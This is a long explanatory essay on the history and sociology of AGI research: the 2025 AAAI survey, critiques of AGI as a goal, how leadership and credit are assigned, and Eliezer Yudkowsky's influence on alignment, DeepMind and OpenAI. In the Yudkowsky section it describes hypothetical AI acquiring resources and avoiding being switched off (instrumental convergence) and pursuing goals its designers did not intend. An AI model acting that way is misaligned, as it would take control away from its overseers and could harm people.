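In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists draw lines between proper science and everything else. He argued that they do this to extend their authority, keep out rivals, and protect their work from outside interference.

AI researchers had good reason to want such a line, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (2025) explains in a report on the future of the field. AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and other computer scientists often regarded it with suspicion. Before deep learning took off, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and emphasised the rigour of their statistics instead. People who thought "AI" sounded disreputable were unlikely to call their work AGI. According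 to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the organisers of a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House also avoided any association with AGI.

The AGI community set its own boundary by calling most other research "narrow". Its members thereby claimed the field's original purpose for themselves, and Bryson objected to this claim. The society still does something similar in its publicity for AGI-26, which promises "not commentators, but the researchers who shaped the field itself".

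Researchers who talked about general intelligence used to risk being seen as cranks. Once language models could do many kinds of work, talking about it could instead improve a researcher's reputation, and a company could attract staff and investors by claiming to be close to AGI.

Gieryn's concept fits both the avoidance and the adoption, so it cannot show how much of the change came from self-interest and how much from evidence. There was certainly new evidence. The AAAI panel members who wrote about safety say that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with sentences in ordinary English.

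### What AI researchers thought in 2025

AAAI's March 2025 report included a survey that people often quote in arguments about AGI. The Decoder reports that 24 experienced researchers worked on the project and another 475 people answered the survey, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. According to Brookings, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

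In a summary of the survey on the forum LessWrong, Teun van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. Someone could choose the first option and still want AGI built, so the 77% figure does not measure opposition to AGI.

The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, which includes robots, and some people may also have skipped those on AGI. In addition, only 19% of respondents worked for companies, although companies were developing the leading models and had the most direct experience of scaling them.

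TechSpot took the survey as a sign that researchers saw diminishing returns from larger models. If that's right, the researchers were too pessimistic about the next 18 months. Astra then mastered unfamiliar games that the leading models of spring 2026 could hardly play, and OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem from a model even stronger than Astra.

It is harder to say whether the 76% were wrong about AGI itself. People still disagree about whether Astra qualifies as AGI and what counts as "current approaches". Astra is a language model that reasons at length before it answers, which one respondent might have called more of the same and another a new approach. The survey is good evidence of what a mostly academic group of researchers expected in early 2025, but not of what they would say now.

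### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as their guiding goal. They are not all outsiders to the AGI community, since one of the 16 authors, Hananel Hazan of Tufts University, was a keynote speaker at the AGI Society's 2025 conference. They argue that researchers should be able to justify their goals on scientific, engineering or social grounds, and that talk of AGI makes this harder by worsening six existing problems:

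- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- **Bad science.** If a goal is vague, researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it.
- **Presumed neutrality.** Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves values, but definitions such as universal intelligence present it as a purely technical matter.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck can decide which goals researchers adopt. For example, they compete for top benchmark scores that say little about how useful a system is.
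- **Generality debt.** Developers who call a tool "general" can put off deciding what it is for, and nobody can test it under normal operating conditions if it has none.
- **Exclusion.** Experts in other disciplines, the people whom AI affects and researchers without huge computers have little say in the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them.

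The argument about Astra supports their complaint about consensus, since Brockman and his critics often meant different things by AGI. Their claim that AGI narrows research is less convincing. Their example is the decades when researchers neglected deep learning while industry put its money into expert systems. But most of the field had given up on general intelligence during that period, so researchers can converge on one approach without having AGI as their goal. The AGI community also uses a wide variety of methods. The companies probably concentrate on large models more because the models have succeeded and are commercially valuable than because the goal is called AGI.

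One possible reply is to keep the goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this reply and admit that they cannot rule out an approach that keeps AGI as a goal and avoids the problems. But they think people value AGI mostly because it gives the whole field one aim, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also think the term is now so hyped that careful definitions will not be enough.

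If researchers do want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it just as deeply. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true for a particular product and group of users, but a goal that specific no longer unites the field.

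Wang's history of AI suggests another reply. AI researchers spent decades on specific problems and produced techniques that are hard to combine. An ambitious shared goal can give people a reason to work on combining them, even if they cannot define the goal exactly. In my view, the vagueness does more harm when a company announces progress towards AGI than when a researcher is deciding what to study.

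### Builders, theorists and safety researchers

People called AGI researchers may do any of three jobs. Builders try to make a working system, as engineers do at OpenAI or on the OpenCog project. Theorists work out what general intelligence is, how to measure it or what an ideal agent would do, and may never build anything. Safety researchers study how such systems could cause harm and how to prevent it.

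The jobs overlap, especially among people connected with Hutter. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), then at the Australian National University, surveyed what they called "the emerging field of AGI safety", so Hutter, who invented AIXI, has worked on both theory and safety. Tom Everitt later joined Google DeepMind, where Ijitoye, Everitt and colleagues (2025) described an approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. They grouped the risks into four areas: misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the way many people and systems interact. They concentrated on technical measures against the first two. Legg is a co-author, so he has worked on safety as well as defining general intelligence and helping to found a company that is trying to build it.

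Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most of the 72 AGI projects in their survey were not active on safety, and that some openly dismissed concerns about it. Academic projects had done particularly little safety work. According to Wang, most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and Wang thinks faster research is the way to solve the remaining safety problems. But some leading academics signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

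A list of AGI projects may not cover all of these jobs, so it can miss some of the experts on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included AIXI, which nobody can run, among their 72 active projects, but they put projects that worked only on safety mechanisms in an appendix. Safety research also has partly separate origins. The AAAI panel members explain that academic AI researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future, so they left the subject to people outside the field, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

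## What makes someone a leader in AGI research

People disagree about who leads AGI research partly because different parts of the field know different people. A theorist known to every reader of the AGI journal may be a stranger to an engineer at OpenAI. People also use the word "leader" in at least five senses. A leader may be someone who was first with an idea or a name, made technical contributions that others build on, founded or runs an organisation that does the work, set the questions that others study, or won recognition through prizes, citations, lists or the press. A person can have a strong claim in one of these senses and none in the others.

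### Evidence for each kind of leadership

Showing that someone was first requires a dated document and a reasonable search for earlier ones. Gubrud's 1997 paper meets this standard for the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Legg's claim to have suggested it independently rests on people's memories. The sociologist Robert Merton found that science gives great weight to originality and priority, and *Merton’s sociology of science* (2009) links this to scientists' recurring disputes over who was first. In deep learning, for example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has complained for years that the most famous researchers give too little credit to earlier work.

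The importance of a technical contribution depends on how much later work relies on it. Citations are a rough guide, since people also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit. Better evidence is that engineers would have to redesign their systems without the contribution. The contributor need not have been the first to have the idea. Backpropagation adjusts a neural network's internal settings by working backwards from its errors, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation behind it in 1970. But a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams did far more to persuade researchers that backpropagation could train useful networks, and developers still use the method to train language models.

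The best evidence that a founder or manager is a leader in AGI research is a decision that changed what researchers did, such as OpenAI's decision to put most of its money into ever larger language models. Founding documents and job titles also count, but a title is weaker evidence because a chief executive may only approve what the scientists propose.

Researchers who set a field's questions often influence people who reject their answers. Chollet criticised Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence at length before offering his own, which is good evidence that Legg and Hutter had raised a question worth answering. In a separate paper, they had also collected more than 70 existing definitions, and Goertzel recommended that paper to his readers in 2011. Chollet has since set a question for the AI industry, where companies now compete for scores on his ARC puzzles.

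Recognition is easy to document, but its meaning depends on who gave it and for what. A Nobel committee examines particular discoveries, whereas a magazine can choose people for any kind of influence, including investors who have never done any research. TIME's editor, Sam Jacobs, described the people in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) as "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI (Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023)).

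### How fame attracts credit

Merton set out his idea of a reward system in science, in which the main reward is recognition from other scientists, at the end of the 1950s, according to *The reward system of science*. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more, and those who have not lose even what they have.

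The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. He found it mainly when scientists of unequal fame write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Before one physicist was famous, it irritated him to see a well-known physicist get the credit for something he had worked out too. After becoming famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

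Merton trusted this testimony because the laureates were admitting to their own unfair advantage. It is good evidence that the effect exists, but interviews with winners cannot show how large it is. He also cited research which found that American physicists gained more recognition for the quality of their work than for its quantity. So a prize is still some evidence of good work, but a large gap in fame between two people is poor evidence of an equally large gap in their contributions.

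AlexNet illustrates both parts of this. It was a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, and its success in a 2012 competition started the deep-learning boom. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wrote the paper. Krizhevsky was the first author but is now much less widely known than the other two. Hinton was already eminent. Sutskever was a student at the time, but he went on to do important independent work at Google and then as OpenAI's chief scientist. Merton's laureates explained that when a junior author does this, people also give them more credit for the earlier paper.

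Recognition also leads to better facilities, which make it easier to do more work that earns recognition. This matters especially in AI, where the largest experiments need computers that only a few organisations can afford.

Some people miss out on honors because there are too few places. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton used "the 41st chair" for people like Descartes, Molière and Proust, who never had one. At most three people can share a scientific Nobel Prize. More than 30 people wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, but only Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 chemistry prize for it.

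*The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) asks why scientists keep giving more credit to famous scientists if they think doing so is a fault. Merton had suggested part of an answer. Each chemist read only about 0.5 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name helped a paper find readers. One laureate worried that nobody would read a student's paper without his name on it, but that the student would get too little credit if he added it.

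### Nine people and five kinds of claim

The table lists nine people in alphabetical order. A dash means the person has no strong claim in that sense. Nearly all the technical work was joint.

| Person | First with an idea or name | Technical work | Organisations | Questions set for others | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | – | – | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015; chief executive since 2019 | – | TIME list, 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
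| Yoshua Bengio | Attention in machine translation, 2014 | Neural language model, 2003 | Founded Mila, a Montreal AI institute, and LawZero, 2025 | Chaired the International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Turing Award, 2018 |
| Ben Goertzel | Co-edited the first book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2006 | OpenCog; a formal definition of generality, 2010 | Workshop, 2006; AGI conferences from 2008 | How to build general intelligence directly, 2006 | "AGI pioneer" in Scientific American, 2026 |
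| Demis Hassabis | – | AlphaGo, 2016; AlphaFold, 2020 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010, and runs it | Whether one program can learn many games, 2015 | Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Boltzmann machine, 1985 | Backpropagation paper, 1986; AlexNet, 2012 | Toronto research group; start-up sold to Google, 2013 | How networks can form their own concepts, 1986 | Turing Award, 2018; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 |
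| Marcus Hutter | AIXI, 2000 | Universal intelligence, 2007 | – | What an ideal agent would do, 2000 | AIXI is among Wang's 13 representative AGI projects |
| Yann LeCun | – | Convolutional networks, 1989 | Founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, 2013 | How machines can learn to predict the physical world, 2022 | Turing Award, 2018 |
| Shane Legg | Suggested the name AGI, about 2002 | Universal intelligence, 2007 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010 | How to measure machine intelligence, 2007 | "AI Scientist" on an open statement, 2023 |
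| Ilya Sutskever | – | AlexNet, 2012; sequence-to-sequence learning, 2014 | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015, and Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | How to control superintelligence, 2023 | TIME list, 2026 |

Attention lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and today's leading language models depend on a later form of it. Sequence-to-sequence learning turns one sequence of words into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. Convolutional networks detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. The Boltzmann machine is an early network that learns which patterns are typical of its data. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

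Goertzel and Hinton both have an entry in every column, but the entries differ in strength. OpenCog has had far less practical influence than backpropagation, and Hinton never organised a community around the idea of AGI. Hutter and Altman hardly overlap, since Hutter's claim to leadership comes from mathematics and Altman's comes from running a company and the attention this brings.

### Hard cases

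Gubrud is the first person known to have used the term "AGI", but he built no AI system and has almost no other claim to being a leader in the field. One of the laureates Merton quotes remembered a man who had an idea for an experiment but could not find anyone to try it. Other scientists eventually did it and won the Nobel Prize, and the man became "a footnote". Gubrud has a weaker claim to credit than that man because he contributed only a phrase, and AGI research would probably have gone much the same way under a different name.

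Legg usually gets the credit instead, perhaps partly because DeepMind is now famous (the Matthew effect). But Goertzel had already credited him in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and almost unknown.

Goertzel led what Musser calls an "iconoclastic community", but today's leading systems owe little to OpenCog. Through his former employee Legg, he may still have influenced the companies that built them, though nobody can tell whether Legg would have taken the same path anyway. At the 2010 AGI conference, Goertzel also presented a paper that formally distinguished how general an intelligence is from how intelligent it is. Levels of AGI made a similar distinction in 2023, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced it.

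Hinton won the Turing Award for work on deep neural networks and the Nobel Prize for discoveries that made machine learning with such networks possible. Neither prize was for work called AGI, but both should still count when judging technical contributions, because today's most general systems are neural networks that depend on this research. The prizes are much weaker evidence that Hinton leads in any other sense, such as defining general intelligence.

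LeCun denies that any intelligence is general, so he would presumably reject the title of leader in AGI. But his own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is close enough to AGI that a think tank's 2020 count of AGI projects would have included a project pursuing it. He has also led as a critic, since Hassabis and Musk both felt they had to answer him.

Altman directs a leading lab without being a researcher. In an editor's letter, Jacobs (2023) called him "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today", a fair description given how much he controls the lab's money, hiring and product releases. But crediting him with the lab's discoveries is a mistake. A laureate in medicine told Zuckerman how this mistake happens in science: readers forget a long list of unfamiliar authors, notice the senior person thanked at the end, and remember the paper as coming from that person's laboratory. TIME's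 *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) reduced the problem by giving Altman a joint entry with Brockman and Chen.

### Scientists and other notable figures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement labels most signatories either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It lists Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sutskever and Legg as AI scientists and Altman as a notable figure.

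The labels generally separate people who do research from people who don't. Dario Amodei, a researcher who became Anthropic's chief executive, is labeled an AI scientist, but his sister Daniela, its president, is not. Two of DeepMind's three founders are labeled scientists, and the third, Mustafa Suleyman, is labeled a notable figure. Joseph Sifakis is also labeled a notable figure despite his Turing Award, which makes sense because he won it for methods of checking hardware and software.

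The AI Extinction Statement's division of signatories into AI scientists and notable figures is rough. The AI scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta and a director of product management at Google DeepMind, while the notable figures include the head of alignment research at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. The organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. That is a reasonable way to confirm that people signed, but it doesn't check whether they were put in the right category.

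Other people sorted the same signatories differently. *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, a LessWrong post, divides them by job and field:

| Signatory | Label on the statement | Heading in the LessWrong post |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AI scientist | Head of a lab |
| Dario Amodei | AI scientist | Head of a lab |
| Sam Altman | Other notable figure | Head of a lab |
| Ray Kurzweil | Other notable figure | Prominent AI researcher |
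| Max Tegmark | AI scientist | Prominent AI researcher |
| Scott Aaronson | AI scientist | Prominent scientist |

The organisers' own press release also groups Hassabis and Amodei with Altman, as chief executives of top labs. The German broadcaster DW mentioned only executives in its headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, although professors greatly outnumber executives among the signatories. Hassabis is both an AI scientist and a chief executive, and readers need both descriptions to learn that he has done research and that he runs a company with a commercial interest in AI.

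### Magazine lists

TIME's categories are broader still. It sorts its hundred people into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). In 2023, 43 of the hundred were company leaders and founders, according to the Philippine Daily Tribune. The innovators that year included the musician Grimes and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2025 list included both Altman and Pope Leo, according to MIT RAISE (2025), whose own director was also on it. In 2026, TIME listed the actor Ben Affleck as an innovator, Sutskever as a thinker and the celebrity Paris Hilton as a shaper.

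TIME chooses people for their influence, so its list can reasonably include a pope or an actor, who can influence how people use AI. A place on the list is therefore not evidence that someone does research.

Absences from the list are even harder to interpret. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on the 2023 list but not the 2026 one, an omission that the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) calls inexplicable. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026), on the Russian site Lifehacker, interprets it as a shift of emphasis from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. That is unlikely, since the 2026 list includes the heads of the chip companies Broadcom, Cerebras and Micron and of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. A simpler explanation is that the editors may have left some people out because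 they had appeared before, as *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) refers to "the best new additions". If so, they made exceptions, since Altman, Musk and the Amodeis were on both lists.

### A panel of "computer scientists"

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether AI threatens humanity. A trade news site covered it under the headline Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and the article begins by calling the guests leading AI researchers. There were four:

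- Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who has also done research on machine learning.
- David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI.
- Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI in 2023.
- Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

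The headline fits Krueger and Zeng. It fits Tegmark only loosely, although the Center for AI Safety had also counted him as an AI scientist. It is wrong about Xue, who told the audience he had studied science and technology policy "for a lifetime", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

Other outlets described the two Chinese guests differently. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, called them AI researchers in its headline. It also reported that a Washington Post editorial opposed to Sanders's approach called them academics, and that Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials" in a story about criticism of the senator. These labels give readers different reasons to trust or distrust what the guests said, since "officials" suggests that they were speaking for a government and "computer scientists"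 suggests technical knowledge.

Xue was qualified to speak as a policy scholar and did not need the wrong label. Sanders asked him whether countries had worked together effectively on the threat from AI, a question that a policy scholar is better placed to answer than most computer scientists. Xue said their efforts were fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slow pace of regulation compared with technology, and rivalry between the major AI powers. Zeng said that all four speakers came "from science and science policy", which is a more accurate description of the panel than the headline.

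Calling someone "a leader in AGI" leaves out what they did and which group of researchers they lead. Hutter is a leader among theorists because of AIXI and universal intelligence. Goertzel led the early AGI community by organising it, and Altman leads a company whose engineers build the systems. These claims are specific enough to check, and all of them can be true at once. Without that detail, two people could argue indefinitely about whether someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky is a leader. The Center for AI Safety listed him among its "Other Notable Figures" and described him as a senior research fellow.

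## Yudkowsky's part in the history of AGI and of AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, is a self-taught American writer and researcher who left school after eighth grade and has no degree. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he still works. Most people know him for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He was also one of the first people to work full time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. People agree less about how much he influenced the rest of AI, partly because some of the largest claims rely on memories recounted years later.

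### From building an AI quickly to making it friendly

The institute was founded to build a powerful AI soon. As a teenager, Yudkowsky had joined the Extropians, an online group of futurists. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own code and so get better at improving itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He was in a hurry partly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which had also worried Gubrud, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Goertzel, who met him in those years, recalls that the teenage Yudkowsky apparently believed nobody else alive was clever enough to build AGI. Goertzel's recollection appears in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's September 2025 profile for The New York Times.

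Yudkowsky did not worry about what such a machine would want. He explained why in a series of autobiographical posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in September 2008. His early reasoning went roughly like this:

1. If some things really are right and others wrong, a more intelligent mind is better placed to find out which.
2. A mind that finds out what is right will do it.
3. So a machine much more intelligent than people will do what is right, and the best thing anyone can do is build it quickly.

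He came to reject the second step. A machine could understand human morality and have no reason to act on it, just as a person can understand the rules of a religion without following them. The idea that intelligence and good intentions are separate traits is now called "orthogonality". A related idea, "instrumental convergence", is that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A machine could therefore harm people without any wish to hurt them.

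He changed his mind over several years. In about 2000 he began to study how to design an AI with goals that are good for people, at first as a precaution in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. He called this "Friendly AI", and in 2001 the institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. According to the 2008 posts, he did not realize until late 2002 that his 1997 designs would have been disastrous if they had worked. The exact dates depend on his memory, but his early writings support the outline, since he was still urging people to hurry towards superintelligence in 1999.

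The next difficulty was saying which goals are good. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal described a goal but gave no method for building an AI that would pursue it.

### Two chapters and a low opinion of AGI researchers

Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that made the name AGI known. He had finished "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002, several years before the book came out. Its main thesis is that intelligence has no single secret. He argued that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", a wish to explain the mind with one simple principle, when evolution had in fact produced many specialised parts that depend on each other. He arranged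 these parts in five levels, each built from the one below:

- code, which in the brain corresponds to neurons
- the senses, such as vision
- concepts, which people abstract from what they perceive
- thoughts, which combine concepts into structures, roughly as a sentence combines words
- deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts solve a problem or make a plan

The same book contains a chapter by Hutter on AIXI, which is about as close as anyone has come to the single principle that Yudkowsky said did not exist. Yudkowsky's chapter ends with the advantages a machine would have over a brain, above all the ability to redesign itself. He proposed no experiment and described no working program. Today's language models did not come from designs like his, and their developers did not have to build the five levels separately.

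His 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", has had far more influence. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. They picture a machine as a kind of person, although human minds occupy only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. They also assume that a machine will do something because it can. He compared this to reasoning that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. Predicting what a machine will do requires knowing its goals as well as its abilities.

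He then argued that the change could be sudden. On a scale of all possible minds, a village idiot and Einstein would be almost the same point, so a machine might pass from one to the other very quickly, even though people think of them as opposite extremes of intelligence. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was slightly larger than the last, and a small change in that ratio made the difference between a reaction that died out and one that grew. Self-improvement might cross a similar threshold.

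Yudkowsky argued that good intentions would not be enough to make an AGI safe, because its designers might fail to give it the goal they had in mind. He told a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All their photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell cloudy weather from sunny. The story is probably a legend, but the fault is real and common. Yudkowsky saw the same fault in a proposal to train machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces. A powerful machine trained this way, he warned, might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. He concluded that researchers had to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built AGI, and that nobody knew how long they had.

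By then he thought poorly of most people who were trying to build AGI. In "Above-Average AI Scientists", one of the September 2008 posts, he wrote that researchers at AGI conferences were strikingly "ordinary". He placed them above the typical attendee of a mainstream AI conference but well below John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, or Peter Norvig. He made an exception for Steve Omohundro, who had recently published an argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek resources and protect themselves. In other posts he wrote of "AGI wannabes", including a creationist with a funded project. He thought they felt they understood minds because they could list the parts of one, and that the danger of their projects had not occurred to them.

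These are Yudkowsky's impressions of other people's intelligence, with nothing to check them against, so they are poor evidence about the researchers and better evidence of where he stood in relation to the AGI community. He went to its meetings, wrote for its first book, and at its 2011 conference presented a paper arguing that no simple rule can capture human values. But he thought most of its members should be talked out of their work.

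But the two groups overlapped. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2008, while he was organising the AGI conferences. In a 2010 blog post, he argued against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel thought that researchers would learn how to make AGI safe mainly by building and studying early versions, but Yudkowsky thought that it could be too late by then, and they still disagree.

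### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

According to DT Next, DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky in 2010. Spectator columnist Sam Alton writes more cautiously in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky "played a role in" the introduction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Some of this is public record. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the August 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which Yudkowsky's institute ran and Thiel helped fund, and Thiel later invested in DeepMind. The introduction took place in private, and people know about it from later accounts by those involved, though nobody seems to dispute that it happened.

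The importance of Yudkowsky's introduction is harder to judge. In *Genius Makers*, a 2021 history of deep learning, the journalist Cade Metz reports that Hassabis and Legg had gone to the conference hoping to reach Thiel. They needed an investor who would take AGI seriously, and there were few. Both were speaking at the conference and Thiel was its main sponsor, so they might well have met him anyway, and the introduction may only have saved them a little effort. But the conference existed because of the institute, and so did much of Thiel's connection with the subject. The institute as a whole therefore probably did more for DeepMind than Yudkowsky's introduction at a party.

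DeepMind might also have found money elsewhere. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, but his investment doesn't show that DeepMind could have raised money without Yudkowsky's influence, because he has said that reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 drew him into the subject. In 2010, at least two of the people willing to fund an AGI company had links to Yudkowsky, who was warning against building AGI carelessly. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

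### Altman's testimony

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Both DT Next and Alton quote the phrase as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. It is unusually good testimony in one respect, because Altman helped make the decision, but he was writing more than seven years later and did not explain what Yudkowsky had done. Yudkowsky could have influenced the decision through conversation, through his essays or through other people who had read them.

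Altman's main point in the message was that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky had by then spent two decades trying to prevent a careless race to AGI, so the compliment was at least partly a tease, and "more than anyone else" should not be taken literally. It also suited Altman, as head of OpenAI, to say that the company's best-known critic had helped bring it about.

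Documents from 2015 fit a more modest version. That February, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman published a blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a May email to Elon Musk, made public in their later lawsuit, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

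OpenAI's founders had at least two reasons for starting it, a fear of superintelligence and a fear of Google. Yudkowsky contributed to the first through his own writing and through Bostrom's. He may also have contributed to the second, because Google's lead came partly from owning DeepMind. The founders also needed money and researchers, which came from Musk, other donors and the deep-learning laboratories where people like Sutskever worked. No document shows whether Altman and Musk would have started OpenAI if Yudkowsky had never written anything.

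Yudkowsky is not proud of the connection. He told Roose that every AI company should be shut down and that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack".

### Bostrom, the textbook and LessWrong

Yudkowsky's effect on Bostrom is easier to document because it is in print. *Superintelligence* (2014) cites him repeatedly, including on the mistake of imagining machines as people, and discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length. The two had also written a chapter together on the ethics of AI. But in 1998, before Yudkowsky's institute existed, Bostrom had already published a paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and both men had taken part in the Extropians' discussions. Bostrom would probably have written some book on the subject anyway, though it would have had a different account of how to choose an AI's goals.

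The credit can be hard to divide. For example, Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that destroys humanity while turning everything into paper clips, but according to DT Next, Yudkowsky says it rests on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. They credited him with proposing that designers build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They wanted a system of checks and balances that would keep its goals friendly through those changes. They also questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion, because some problems may be too hard for any algorithm to solve efficiently, however intelligent the machine.

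The textbook's passage on Yudkowsky is the best early evidence that leading AI researchers took him seriously. Norvig knew him, having spoken at the institute's 2007 conference, but professors all over the world assign the textbook, so it has to be acceptable to many people who did not know him. The passage appears in a discussion of ethics and risks near the end of a very long book. Students learned from it that Yudkowsky had framed a problem, but they learned none of their methods for building AI from him.

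Yudkowsky founded the discussion site LessWrong in February 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, where he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main writers. Its early content consisted largely of his several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI, which MIRI published as an ebook in 2015. In 2010 he began a long Harry Potter fan fiction designed to teach the same habits of thought. Roose reports in DT Next that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that the story inspired their choice of career.

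The site's founding is documented, and its public archive shows that people who work on alignment have argued there for years. The evidence that it influenced their careers comes from their own accounts. They may have been reading Yudkowsky because they were already interested in AI. Nobody has counted how many would otherwise have chosen another profession, or how many went on to make AI safer and how many only made it more capable.

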